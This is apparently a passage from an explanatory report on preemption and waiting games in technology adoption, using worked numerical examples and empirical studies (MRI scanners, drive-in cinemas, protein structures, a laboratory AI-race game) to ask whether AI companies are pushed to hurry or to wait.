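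An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Firms A and B earn nothing in a new market until they adopt a technology. A firm that has adopted alone earns 10 a year, and each firm earns 4 a year once both have adopted. The discount rate, the rate at which a payment loses value for each year it is delayed, is 10 percent. Adoption costs 100 at the start, and the cost falls at a rate of 20 percent a year, to $100e^{-0.2t}$ in year *t*.

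Suppose A has already adopted and B is deciding when to follow. Each year of delay loses B a profit of 4. It also saves B about 30 percent of the cost, made up of the 20 percent fall in price and the 10 percent B can earn on its money in the meantime. B should therefore adopt when 30 percent of the cost has fallen to 4, which happens at about year 10.1, when the cost is 13.3. B's gain, meaning the value today of all its profits minus the cost, is

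$$\frac{4}{0.1}e^{-0.1 \times 10.07} - 100e^{-0.3 \times 10.07} \approx 14.6 - 4.9 = 9.7$$

A firm that knows it will be first loses 10 a year by waiting instead of 4, so it adopts when 30 percent of the cost equals 10. That is at about year 5.5, when the cost is 33.3. It then has the market to itself until B arrives in year 10.1. Its gain is

$$\frac{10}{0.1}\left(e^{-0.549} - e^{-1.007}\right) + \frac{4}{0.1}e^{-1.007} - 100e^{-1.648} \approx 21.2 + 14.6 - 19.2 = 16.6$$

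### Why the rivals hurry

In Reinganum's game, the firms choose their adoption dates at the start and can't change them. Firm A picks year 5.5 and gains 16.6, while firm B picks year 10.1 and gains 9.7. B would prefer A's position but can't profitably take it. If B committed to year 5.4, A would still adopt at year 5.5, so B would have the market to itself for about a month and gain only 3.8.

In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) let each firm watch the other and respond, which changes the result. If B adopts at year 5.4, A no longer has a reason to adopt at year 5.5, because a follower does best by waiting until year 10.1. Moving a month earlier therefore gives B more than four years alone in the market and a gain of almost 16.6. But A can work this out too and would rather adopt at year 5.3, so B would rather adopt at year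 5.2, and so on.

| First firm adopts in | Cost at that date | First firm's gain | Second firm's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 81.9 | −5.5 | 9.7 |
| Year 2 | 67.0 | 5.1 | 9.7 |
| Year 2.7 | 58.7 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| Year 4 | 44.9 | 15.0 | 9.7 |
| Year 5.5 | 33.3 | 16.6 | 9.7 |

The undercutting stops at about year 2.7. Before then, a firm would rather follow than lead, because the technology would be so expensive that even seven or eight years alone in the market would not make up for the price. One firm adopts at year 2.7 and the other at year 10.1, and either is equally likely to go first. Each gains 9.7.

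Economists call this outcome *rent equalization*, where a rent is what a firm gains compared with staying out. Going first was worth 6.8 more than following, but the first firm loses that whole advantage by adopting nearly three years sooner, at a cost of 58.7 instead of 33.3. The second firm gains exactly what it would have gained without the race.

This makes the rush hard to stop by agreement. If the firms could bind themselves to Reinganum's dates, their joint gain would rise from 19.5 to 26.3, but the firm that moved first would get the whole increase. The other firm would have no reason to sign unless its rival paid it to. An agreement between AI companies or governments to slow down would have the same problem if it locked in the current order, because whoever was behind would give up a chance to lead and get nothing in return.

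Adoption at year 2.7 is too early for the firms, but not necessarily for their customers, who get the technology sooner. Weeds (2002), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, studied a similar race for a patent. If the public always receives the same share of an invention's value, the best timing for society is what two cooperating firms would choose, and the preemptive race starts too soon. The race would be better for society only if early investment had a large extra benefit for consumers.

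The same reasoning applies to testing. Waiting to release an AI model can reduce the expense of releasing it, and it also allows more testing, which reduces the harm from flaws. Two companies that each fear the other will release first would then cut testing time until releasing first was no longer an advantage.

### What a head start does

The firms in the example start level, but the use-it-or-lose-it argument is about a firm that is already ahead. Suppose B always pays what A would have paid a year or two earlier. Then A can wait until just before B would be willing to go first.

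| B's delay | A adopts in | A's gain | B adopts in | B's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 2.7 | 9.7 | Year 10.1 | 9.7 |
| 1 year | Year 4.1 | 17.3 | Year 11.1 | 8.8 |
| 2 years | Year 5.5 | 20.6 | Year 12.1 | 8.0 |

A one-year lead roughly halves the amount by which A adopts early and leaves it with most of the advantage of going first. With a lead of about 22 months or more, A can adopt on the date it would have chosen without B. A shorter lead is enough if the cost falls faster, about eight months at three times the rate.

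In this game, a leader only has to move early enough to beat its rival, so its date depends on when the rival will be ready. Rivals that are nearly level have the most to fear. That describes the top American AI companies, which were almost level in mid-2026, better than it describes the United States and China. If the game is a fair guide, the American companies' fear of each other probably causes more haste than their fear of China.

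A lead that is about to disappear gives some reason to hurry. If A expected its two-year lead to be gone by year 4, it would again have to worry about B adopting before year 5.5. But A's reason to hurry would still depend on when B became a threat, so anything that delayed B would also give A more time.

### When both firms can wait

Fudenberg and Tirole also found that if a firm gains little by preempting its rival, both firms may adopt late and at the same time. *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* (Steg, 2016) plots such a case, in which the firms already earn something from their old technology.

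Two changes to the worked example show how fear of being beaten can make firms move too early. Each firm now earns 2 a year until one adopts. While only one firm has adopted, it earns 7 a year instead of 10, and its rival earns nothing. Once both have adopted, each earns 4 a year.

A firm that adopted first would do best to do so at about year 9.0. Its rival would follow at year 10.1, so the first firm would have the new technology to itself for only 13 months. Its total gain, including earlier profits from the old technology, would be 22.7. If both firms instead wait until year 13.5 and adopt together, each gains 23.4. Neither can gain more by adopting earlier, so they can keep waiting without an agreement.

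The firms could still race, however. If each expects the other to adopt early, one of them adopts at year 5.2 and both gain only 17.9. The same two firms can therefore end up in either outcome, depending on what they expect of each other. Fudenberg and Tirole argue that joint late adoption is more reasonable to expect, since both firms prefer it. Weeds accepts the same argument for patent races and calls preemption in such a case "attack as a means of defence".

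A leader who keeps announcing that a race is under way may therefore help to cause one. That applies only where waiting together is stable. In the original example, where going first was worth 16.6 and following 9.7, the firms' belief in each other's patience would not have helped, because each would have wanted to take advantage of that patience by going first.

### What uncertainty changes

Each firm in these examples knows everything about the other. *Reputations in the adoption of a new technology* (Hendricks, 1992) considers a firm that suspects its rival may be an *imitator*, which can copy an adopter but lacks the skills and equipment to go first. An innovator that lets year 2.7 pass without adopting then looks more like an imitator, and its rival worries less about being beaten. Innovators therefore have a reason to delay so that they pass for imitators. They wait for a while, and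 then each adopts at a random time.

In the original example, Hendricks's equations imply that the firms keep a share of the lost 6.8 equal to the probability that the rival is an imitator. If each firm thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its rival is an imitator, its expected gain rises from 9.7 to 10.4, and neither adopts before year 2.8. At 50 percent, the gain is 13.2 and the earliest adoption date is year 3.4. A small chance of facing an imitator has a larger effect when delay helps the follower almost as much as the leader, which is not the case here.

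DeepSeek's work on reasoning suggests that some Chinese AI companies can invent as well as copy. If they mostly copied, they would resemble Hendricks's imitators, and a leader would have less reason to fear that they would go first.

Secrecy about progress has a similar effect. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) models two firms that improve an invention in private and each decide when to stop and patent it. A firm can't see how good its rival's version is, only that the rival hasn't patented yet. Early on, the rival probably has little to patent, so the firm waits for a valuable improvement. As time passes, it becomes more afraid that the rival is about to patent, so it becomes willing to patent less and less valuable versions.

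If both firms could see each other's progress, the fear of being beaten would be strongest from the start and the race would end sooner. When results are more likely to leak, firms may rush to patent less important inventions. Even with secrecy, firms whose payoffs depend only on their own inventions stop earlier than a team sharing its profits would.

Bobtcheff and Mariotti (2012), in *Potential competition in preemption games*, found that rushing also destroys less value when a firm doesn't know whether it has a competitor. Every leading AI company now knows it has competitors, but a secret government project might not know whether it has any.

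Uncertainty about the prize gives firms another reason to wait. In Weeds's model, the value of a patent rises and falls at random, and a firm can't recover what it spends on research. A firm without competitors therefore waits until the patent is worth clearly more than the research costs. For example, if the patent's value has no upward trend and a volatility of 20 percent a year, the interest rate is 4 percent, and research succeeds almost at once, the firm waits until the patent is worth twice the cost. With a competitor, one firm starts when the patent is worth only what the research costs, so the whole benefit of waiting is lost.

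Weeds finds that when research takes a long time to succeed, competition can instead make firms delay. A head start is worth less because the rival can still win after joining late, and the rival is likely to join soon because its own chance may disappear. Each firm then holds back to avoid setting off a race, and both wait longer than a firm without competitors would. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack at a moderate pace until one tries to break away. Once the race starts, both firms invest at once and spend more on research than two cooperating firms would. Firms are more likely to wait together when the patent's value is more volatile, success takes longer or the interest rate is higher.

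Waiting together is also riskier when conditions can change. Steg shows that while firms wait for a better market, it may get worse instead, until only one of them can profitably invest. Going first is then an advantage again, and the race resumes. Hendricks finds that joint adoption also breaks down if the technology might fail. Depending on how bad failure would be, each firm wants either to adopt just before its rival or to let the rival try the technology first.

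### More than two firms

Adding a third firm can delay the first adoption in this game. With the original numbers and a firm C added, each firm earns 2 a year once all three have adopted. After the first firm adopts, the other two race to be second. The winner adopts at year 7.7 and the last firm at year 13.5. The first firm therefore has the market to itself until year 7.7 instead of year 10.1, which makes going first worth less. It adopts at year 3.8, about a year later than it did with one rival. Each firm gains 3.4, compared with 9.7 when there were two firms.

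Rivals may also move at the same moment without copying or learning from each other. If two adopters could earn 8 a year each and three could earn 4 each, firms would compete so hard to be second that a period as the only adopter would no longer be worth its cost. The first two firms would both adopt at year 4.2. Two companies that release similar products in the same week may both be trying to avoid coming third, though an outsider might suspect that one had copied the other.

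The gains are equal in these examples because a firm earns nothing before it adopts, so a later adopter loses nothing if the others start early. Fudenberg and Tirole show that with more than two firms, the threat of preemption does not always equalize gains. *Market structure and the diffusion of new technology* (Reinganum 1981) shows that any number of identical firms still adopt one after another if they must all commit to dates in advance.

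### Evidence that firms behave this way

Few studies had tested these models directly when Hoppe surveyed the field. The best evidence for preemption came from American daily newspapers deciding between 1964 and 1967 whether to buy offset presses. David Genesove found that in towns where one of two newspapers had closed, the survivor was less likely to adopt the new press. That fits the idea that a rival speeds up adoption, although a town that has just lost a newspaper may also be a poor place to invest. A study of computer-controlled machine tools in Britain found that a firm's size and its expectations about prices affected when it adopted, but there was little evidence that firms cared where they came in the order of adoption.

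Laboratory experiments suggest that people hurry less than the theory predicts. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to end the game and take the money in their own account, or pass and add to the other player's account. Passing increases the total, but in theory the first player should stop immediately for fear of what the other will do next. Hendricks reports that when Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey ran a version of the game, only 37 of 662 games ended at the first move. The results fitted a model in which players thought there was a small chance that their opponent was an altruist. The players were not companies with billions of dollars at stake, so the experiment is better evidence that people don't reason perfectly backward from the end of a game than that AI companies would be patient.

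### How AI development differs

The firms in these models choose one date, pay one cost and never decide again. This suits the act-now argument better than the keep-moving argument, which is about how fast to work every month. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a November 2026 paper, models laboratories that choose a continuing pace. It finds that more laboratories make each one race harder, provided that their number alone doesn't change the danger. Adding firm C, by contrast, delayed the first adoption.

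Some economists have studied repeated adoption, which is closer to a series of model releases. Riordan and Salant (1994) found that if two firms compete on price, the same firm makes every adoption, and the cost of staying ahead uses up all its profits. Hoppe notes that under other kinds of competition, firms may respond to each other's moves in turn. AI looks more like the second pattern so far, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all held first place since 2024.

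*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, models a race with several stages and reaches a different answer. The first firm to make a discovery wins the patent, and two firms that both kept going would lose money on average. If the firm that is behind can never overtake, it gives up at once, even if the leader's head start is tiny, and the leader has no rival to fear. If it can overtake, for instance by being first to make some preliminary discovery, the firms compete hard while they are close, and one drops out when the other gets far enough ahead. Followers in AI have reason to keep going in either case, because a company can sell its models without being first.

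In the models, the technology also gets cheaper without anyone doing anything. But much of the fall in the cost of an AI model of a given ability comes from the developers' own research, so if they all slowed down, the cost would fall more slowly too. Waiting together would then gain them less than the examples suggest, unless they spent the time on something useful such as testing.

The preemption result also depends on rivals seeing each other's moves and reacting. Hoppe points out that Reinganum's game is equivalent to one in which firms never learn of each other's adoption, while Fudenberg and Tirole assume they learn almost immediately. AI companies fall in between. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that rivals learn of a company's internal abilities only after a lag, and Anthropic's staff were using Claude Mythos Preview weeks before outsiders could. A company that moves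 ahead in secret can't discourage its rivals, since they don't know they are behind. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues show that a lag also lets a follower catch up before the leader can respond, so less secrecy between the two would make the leader's position more secure but could also make the follower give up.

Finally, the first firm in these examples keeps the market to itself until its rival chooses to pay the full cost. If the rival can copy cheaply, following may be more profitable than leading, and each firm may wait for the other to move first. The possibility of a disaster that would hurt every developer also changes the firms' calculation, and *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) both include it in their models.

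## When does easy copying make firms wait instead?

Firms wait when copying a rival is so quick and cheap that it is more profitable than going first. Economists call this a *second-mover advantage*. It turns a race into a *waiting game*, in which each firm hopes the other will move first. Fast erosion can therefore weaken the incentive to hurry, because a lead earns less when rivals soon copy it. But even a small lasting benefit from being first can restart the race, and AI companies seem to expect one.

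### The race with cheap copying

In the earlier example, where a lone adopter earns 10 a year and two adopters earn 4 each, the fear of being beaten led one firm to adopt at year 2.7. Keep the same discount rate and falling cost, but suppose the second firm can copy the first one year later, for a fifth of what adoption costs by then. A firm that goes first in year *t* gains

$$100\left(e^{-0.1t}-e^{-0.1(t+1)}\right)+40e^{-0.1(t+1)}-100e^{-0.3t}$$

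Its best date is about year 9.4, when its earnings have a present value of 17.8 and its cost 5.9, for a gain of 11.9. The copier earns nothing for another year, but it pays so little that it gains more, 13.2.

Each firm would therefore rather follow, but if neither moves, both lose money. *Quick or Persistent?* (Steg and Thijssen, 2015) shows that each firm gives in and adopts at a rate equal to the yearly cost of waiting divided by the extra value of following. At year 10, waiting costs a firm about 0.19 a year and following is worth 0.74 more than leading, so each gives in at a rate of about 25 percent a year. That rate rises steeply, and by about year 10.5 there is an even chance that one firm has adopted. The wait must end by year 11.0, when a year alone in the market becomes worth more than the copier's saving.

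On average each firm gains 11.9, compared with 9.7 in the race. Customers do worse, since they get the technology almost eight years later.

The length of the copying delay matters a lot. Throughout the table, a copy costs a fifth of the full cost.

| Time needed to copy | When the first firm adopts | Each firm's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | After a wait, between years 9.7 and 14.2 | 10.8 |
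| One year | After a wait, between years 9.4 and 11.0 | 11.9 |
| 18 months | About year 9.1, with almost no wait | 12.9 |
| Three years | In a race, at year 6.3 | 14.5 |

Slower copying thus brings the first adoption forward. Measures against distillation could have the same side effect in AI. They would help American companies keep their lead over China, but also make it more valuable for each company to beat the others.

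### How cheap a copy has to be

Billette de Villemeur and colleagues let the second firm enter whenever it likes and ask what price of imitation separates a race from a waiting game. If *m* is the profit of a lone firm divided by the profit of each of two firms, and β measures how little the firms gain by waiting, the dividing line as a share of the first firm's cost is

$$\left(\frac{1+\beta(m-1)}{m^{\beta}}\right)^{1/(\beta-1)}$$

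In the example, *m* is 2.5 and β is 1.5, so firms wait if copying costs less than about 68 percent of the original price. If a firm alone in the market earned five times as much as one sharing it, copying would have to cost less than 39 percent of the original price. Cheap copying is therefore necessary for a second-mover advantage but not sufficient. More uncertainty about future demand lowers β and makes waiting more likely.

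The firms' combined profits are highest at the copying cost that separates racing from waiting, where neither wastes anything. The public may be better off if copying costs more than that, since firms ignore much of what customers gain from early adoption. But this argument leaves out any harm from a technology that arrives too soon.

Higher demand can make firms wait. In *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty with First- and Second-mover Advantages* (Dai, Jiang and Wang, 2023), the second firm pays less to enter. For some costs, the firms race when demand is moderate but hold back when it is higher, because a copier would then enter sooner and leave the first firm less time alone in the market. The delays are much less wasteful if the firms settle in advance who will go first. In the example, settling the order would leave the leader no worse off. It would adopt at year 9.4 and still gain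 11.9, while the follower would gain the full 13.2.

### Learning from the first mover

A follower can also save money by waiting to see whether the technology works. In Hoppe's model, the first adoption reveals to everyone whether a technology is profitable. If it isn't, the leader has paid for the failure and the follower stays out. The firms race if success is likely and wait if it is unlikely enough. With the original numbers and no cheap copying, they start to wait when the chance of success falls below about two in three.

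Hendricks adds doubt about whether a firm's rival can innovate. Such doubt made firms more patient in the race, but it makes them less patient in a waiting game, because a firm that sees its rival hold back becomes more convinced that the rival cannot go first. It then has less reason to keep waiting and eventually adopts. The firms still wait longer than is efficient, because each tries to make the other take the risk.

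AI companies learn more easily from each other's successes, as they did from OpenAI's o1, than from each other's failures. A failed training run usually stays secret, so rivals may repeat it. Waiting therefore helps less than in Hoppe's model, where everyone learns of both successes and failures.

Evidence from other industries suggests that going first is risky. Hoppe cites a study of 50 markets by Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis, in which almost half of the pioneers failed and later entrants did better on average. Earlier studies had left out the pioneers that failed, which made pioneers look more successful. But waiting too long also hurts firms. Among 112 new French industrial products, followers did better the earlier they entered.

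### Waiting for a better version

Firms may also wait to sell something better, even if they can't copy each other. *Better Late than Early* (Dutta, Lach and Rustichini, 1993) models two firms that each choose one moment to launch while the available quality improves over time. The first to launch has the market to itself until the other, which has kept developing, launches a better product. If customers differ enough in how much they care about quality, both products can sell at a profit. When some customers hardly care about quality, the better product earns about four times as much a year as the other.

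The firms may still race, but Dutta and colleagues also describe a "maturation" outcome, in which the first firm launches on the date that suits it best and the second earns more over its lifetime. An established firm may have to go first. A newcomer can commit to being second by letting its own best launch date pass.

Later work changed the conditions for this result. Hoppe reports that in a version of the model where quality improves at no cost, firms always race, because time alone in the market is worth more than a better product. Hoppe-Wewetzer and Lehmann-Grube (2001), in *Second-Mover Advantages in Dynamic Quality Competition*, found that a waiting game appears once research is expensive enough, and that the second mover's advantage grows as research costs rise.

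The extremely high cost of frontier AI research might favour waiting, but in these models each firm again launches only once, whereas an AI company can replace an inferior system within months.

A firm may also delay because its old product still earns money. In *A Reverse War of Attrition*, Stańczak and Struski (2026) study firms that profit from waiting while they use up a resource such as inventory or the remaining life of a machine. The firm that moves last can earn more for a time, but it also incurs a penalty, which limits the delay. An AI company whose current model sells well has a similar reason to hold back the next one until a rival's model starts to take its customers.

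### Why AI companies still race

The waiting game in the altered example depends on the copy earning as much as the original. In the model by Sen and colleagues, the copy is always somewhat worse, so customers who care most about quality stay with the leader while others buy the cheaper copy. If the leader earns 6 a year after the copy appears and the copier earns 2, firms race again, and the first adopts at about year 2.5, even earlier than when copying was expensive. A much smaller difference is enough to stop firms from waiting, as long as the leader keeps a little more than 4.2 a year and the copier gets less than 3.8.

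So two leads of the same length can create opposite incentives. Some leads are valuable only while they last. For example, a company can charge more for the best coding model until a rival matches it. If rivals copy twice as fast, that extra income roughly halves, and so does the reason to hurry. Other leads offer a lasting gain, such as customers who stay after rivals catch up. Faster copying gives the leader less time to secure that gain but doesn't necessarily make it smaller. The argument that a leader must hurry because its lead is eroding depends on a lasting gain of this kind.

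The income from a single model is a weak reason to race. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's gross profit during the four months when GPT-5 was its main model probably did not cover its research costs in the four months before the launch. But the model may still have been a good investment, because it attracted customers, probably gave OpenAI knowledge that helped with later models, and made it easier to raise money for chips and researchers, which rivals can't copy.

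Anthropic's run-rate revenue, its recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from $14 billion in February 2026 to $30 billion in April. It had passed $47 billion by the company's next funding announcement, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, which warns that the figures are not directly comparable with those of most public software companies. OpenAI led Epoch AI's index throughout those months, so Anthropic's growth is better evidence that it pays to be near the front with a product people want than that it pays to be first.

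Whether such customers stay is less certain. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, says that benchmark leads have a half-life of six to twelve months but switching costs do not. It argues that companies have built Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code so deeply into their software development that a better model elsewhere would not displace it. That is an analyst's judgement, and companies have used these tools for only a year or two. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) models the same problem and finds that a developer's early price and openness affect whether customers who build on its model later move to a new entrant. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) called Anthropic's lead potentially fleeting and noted that some companies were already looking for cheaper models.

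The largest lasting gain would be a lead that compounds because the leader's AI speeds up its AI research. The hope of such a lead is a stronger reason to race than any of this commercial evidence.

### Microsoft's second place

Microsoft shows how waiting can work. Mustafa Suleyman, its AI chief, told CNBC in April 2025 that it was cheaper to let the leading developers go first and wait three to six months. Windows Central quotes him as calling the strategy "a very tight second". A year later he said there was "an enormous advantage in being just behind the frontier", partly because Microsoft could use preview versions of the best models. In *Microsoft doesn't mind following the leader on AI*, Albergotti (2026) thought Suleyman was partly making the best of a bad position, but agreed that many customers would accept a slightly worse model that ran more efficiently.

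Microsoft's wait was partly forced. Its contract with OpenAI had barred it from pursuing its own research on human-level AI and limited the size of the models it could train, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *Fortune*. By June 2026 the company was hurrying to build frontier models itself. According to Semafor, Suleyman said Microsoft had taken six months to match what had been the state of the art a few months before. He also said Microsoft refused to distil other companies' models, so even a follower that gives up the cheapest kind of copying can catch up fast if it has enough money.

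Microsoft had also gone first and lost its advantage. It was early with its Copilot assistants, but OpenAI's ChatGPT, Claude and the programming tool Cursor overtook them, even though Microsoft's control of Windows and Office should have made switching hard.

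## What have people done when they feared being beaten?

People who feared being beaten have usually hurried, but seldom as much as players do in the simplest preemption game. In that game, rushing wipes out the whole advantage of going first, whereas owners of early drive-in cinemas lost only about 1 percent of their expected value by rushing. The clearest cases of haste involve rivals who could not tell who was ahead. There is hardly any evidence about leaders who watched their lead shrink.

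### Hospitals and MRI scanners

A hospital that competes with others has two reasons to buy a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner early. It can attract patients who would otherwise go to a hospital that has one, which economists call *business stealing*. It can also make buying a scanner less attractive to its neighbours, which is called *preemption*. Purchase dates alone aren't enough to tell which reason mattered.

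Schmidt-Dengler (2006), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption: The Case of MRI*, used a timing game to separate preemption from business stealing. He estimated what a scanner earned and cost by comparing American hospitals in different markets, using records of when they adopted MRI, how many competitors they had and how much demand there was. He then used the estimates to work out what hospitals would have done in other circumstances. Competition substantially changed adoption dates and hospitals' combined payoffs, mostly through business stealing. Preemption explained "a significant but small share" of the change.

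In the earlier example of two firms and a falling cost, cooperating firms would have one adopt at year 5.5 and the other never adopt, because a lone adopter earns 10 a year and two adopters earn only 8 between them. Their combined gain would be 38.5. If they competed but committed to dates in advance, the second firm would adopt at year 10.1 to take business from the first, and the combined gain would fall to 26.3. Racing lowers it to 19.5. Business stealing therefore lowers the combined gain by 12.2, and preemption lowers it by another 6.8, about a third of the total loss.

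Reassuring competitors may not be enough to slow a race. A hospital that trusted its neighbour to wait would have no need to preempt it, but could still win patients by buying a scanner. If AI companies are like hospitals in this respect, they would keep releasing models quickly to win customers even if none feared a surprise from the others.

The comparison with AI is loose because hospitals buy a finished machine that their neighbours soon hear about, while AI companies build their own models and partly hide them. Schmidt-Dengler's estimates also depend on hospitals having behaved roughly as his game assumes.

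### Drive-in cinemas and disk drives

Drive-in cinemas offer a more direct test of preemption. *Preemptive Entry and Technology Diffusion* (Gil, Houde and colleagues, 2024) studied the American market from 1945 to 1957. Opening early would not change much in small or large markets, where owners could be fairly sure how many cinemas there would eventually be, but in a medium-sized market it might determine whether a rival ever opened. If owners were trying to deter rivals, early openings should therefore be most common in medium-sized markets, and they were. Ordinary growth in demand would not obviously produce this pattern.

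The version published in 2026 estimates that preemption increased early entry by up to 40 percent. The 2021 working paper put the figure at up to 50 percent in medium-sized markets, and found that the rush did not change the long-run number of cinemas. It also estimated that the rush raised entry costs by 5 percent on average but lowered firms' expected value by only 1 percent.

AI may be more like a large market, since China will keep developing it whether or not an American company moves first. In that case, a leader could gain time by hurrying but could not keep its rivals out. Someone who expects self-improving AI to make a small lead permanent could reply that moving first would decide whether anyone else could compete.

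Established firms can also be slow to act on their fears. Igami (2013), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, studied makers of computer hard drives between 1981 and 1998. The incumbents had lower costs than new entrants and strong incentives to preempt them, but they still innovated later. Igami attributes at least 51 percent of the delay to cannibalization, because new drives would have taken sales from the incumbents' old ones. Cannibalization is probably weaker in AI, because a company can move its customers to a new model without selling them a new device. But the hard drive study shows that a leader's reasons to wait can outweigh a good reason to hurry.

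### Biologists racing to publish

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Teams beaten to a discovery were less likely to publish in top journals and received 21 percent fewer citations than the teams that published first.

The same economists asked whether the fear of losing makes the science worse. For *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) selected 20,434 structures that scientists had deposited in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures, between 1993 and 2018. Each was the first of its kind.

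They measured speed as the time between collecting X-ray data and depositing the structure, which averaged a year and a half. For quality, they combined three scores: how fine a detail the data could show, how well the finished model fitted the data, and how many of the protein's building blocks sat at implausible angles. With these scores, they could compare work on different proteins without relying on citations, which also reflect how interesting a protein is.

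Competition was harder to measure, because laboratories work in secret and scientists react to the rivals they expect, whether or not those rivals exist. Hill and Stein could see afterwards when two teams had been working on the same protein at once, which was true of about 7 percent of the structures. To estimate how much competition scientists expected, they predicted how often other scientists would cite each structure, using facts known beforehand, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. They called this prediction the protein's potential. Proteins at the 90th percentile of potential were about 60 percent more likely to be part of a race than those at the 10th.

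| Comparison | Time taken | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| High-potential and low-potential proteins | 2.5 months shorter | 0.7 standard deviations lower |
| The same, after subtracting the pattern among less competitive groups | Over 4 months shorter | 0.4 standard deviations lower |
| Human proteins and those of other species | About 2 months shorter | 0.2 standard deviations lower |

A loss of 0.7 standard deviations would take an average structure down to about the 24th percentile, and a loss of 0.4 to about the 34th. Haste may not account for all of the larger loss, because important proteins might be harder to study. Adjusting for protein size reduced that loss by only a tenth. Individual senior scientists also produced worse structures for their high-potential proteins than for their other proteins, so careless scientists choosing popular topics can't explain the whole loss.

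Hill and Stein used structural genomics groups to isolate the effect of competition. These publicly funded teams aim to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. They published only 19 percent of their structures in journals, compared with 83 percent for other laboratories, so they had less reason to worry about coming first. The quality of their structures also fell as potential rose, but less steeply. Hill and Stein's preferred estimate of the damage from competition is the difference of 0.4 standard deviations, which they consider conservative.

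The groups also deposited their structures more than a year sooner on average, partly because they seldom wrote papers. Their proteins were somewhat simpler, but the comparison suggests that scientists can work fast without a race.

Structures that were in fact in a race took about five months less than others but were almost equal in quality, which fits less well with the idea that racing lowers quality. Hill and Stein think their measure of races is too noisy to show the loss, since many scientists hurry to beat rivals who don't exist. To get around this problem, they compare human proteins, which attract more teams, with those of other species. But if the loss grew in proportion to the chance of a race, this comparison would imply that a race that was certain to happen lowers quality by seven standard deviations, which is too much to believe. Human proteins may differ in some other way,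 or the effect may level off as a race becomes more likely. The claim that scientists speed up is therefore more secure than any exact figure for lost quality.

A survey experiment supports both claims. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. Some read that a rival was almost certainly working on the same thing, and others that this was very unlikely. The first group said they would finish in 11 months, and the second group said 17. The first group also planned slightly fewer quality checks. Their overall score was 3.4 percent lower, and their scores for repeating the main experiment or running extra ones were 5 to 10 percent lower. In a wider survey of more than 8,000 scientists, expected competition shortened the planned time in every field. The answers were about imaginary projects, and only about a tenth of the structural biologists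 who received the survey completed it.

The loss of quality had practical consequences. About 35 percent of the structures from ordinary laboratories lacked the detail that drug designers need. Later teams recovered most of the lost quality, but usually had to run a new experiment, at about $120,000 each. Hill and Stein put the total cost of improving rushed structures at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. Similar repairs may not be possible after a serious AI accident.

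### An AI race in the laboratory

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had each participant play a company racing one other company towards "technological supremacy". They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. The participants' average age was 28, and 44 percent were South African.

In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points that round. Two Safe players earned 1 point each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each, but if only one player chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

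A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything, a risk that losers did not face. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

In the 90 percent group, two players who always chose Safe could expect about 59 points each, and two who always chose Unsafe only about 7. But a player who made a single Unsafe move in a nine-round game against an always-Safe rival could expect 99. A tiny lead won the whole prize, so each player had a strong reason to choose Unsafe at least once, even though both did well if they always chose Safe.

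Players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time in both the 60 and 90 percent groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60 percent, and that players' attitudes to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. In a typical game, a player would choose Unsafe about 46 percent of the time after the rival played Safe and about 67 percent of the time after the rival played Unsafe. These percentages are a rough conversion of the regression results, and the analysis can't prove that one player's move caused the other's.

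The title's claim about falling behind has much weaker support. A simple regression shows no clear difference between players who were ahead and behind, and if anything the leaders chose Unsafe slightly more often. A difference appears only when the regression accounts for what both players had just done. The estimates from that second regression imply the following changes in the odds of choosing Unsafe for each step a player was ahead.

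| Previous round | Change in the odds of Unsafe per step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both players chose Safe | 26% lower |
| Only the rival chose Unsafe | 8% lower |
| Only this player chose Unsafe | 19% higher |
| Both players chose Unsafe | 23% higher |

Only the drop after two Safe moves is a reported finding, and it is barely significant. If there were no real effect, chance would produce a result this strong about one time in twenty. Fernández Domingos and Han found it in an analysis they had not planned in advance. Leaders may therefore have relaxed after two Safe moves, but there is little sign that they did so once both sides were taking risks.

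For a leader, the rival's reaction matters more than its own position. If followers copy the leader's risks, a leader that cuts corners to protect its lead may find its rival doing the same. There is also some hope for restraint, since players were more likely to choose Safe when their rivals had just done so. But this depends on rivals being able to see that restraint. The players saw each other's moves, progress and accumulated risk after every round, which AI companies generally can't.

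The game probably exaggerates the pressure to race by giving no prize for second place, since a second-placed AI company can still earn billions. It probably understates the pressure in another way, because an Unsafe player risked only their own earnings, and a company may take more risks if other people would bear much of the harm. The players were also anonymous, had no way to make an agreement and were competing for £2. A chief executive with a board, regulators and a reputation might behave quite differently.

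### Who hurries, and by how much

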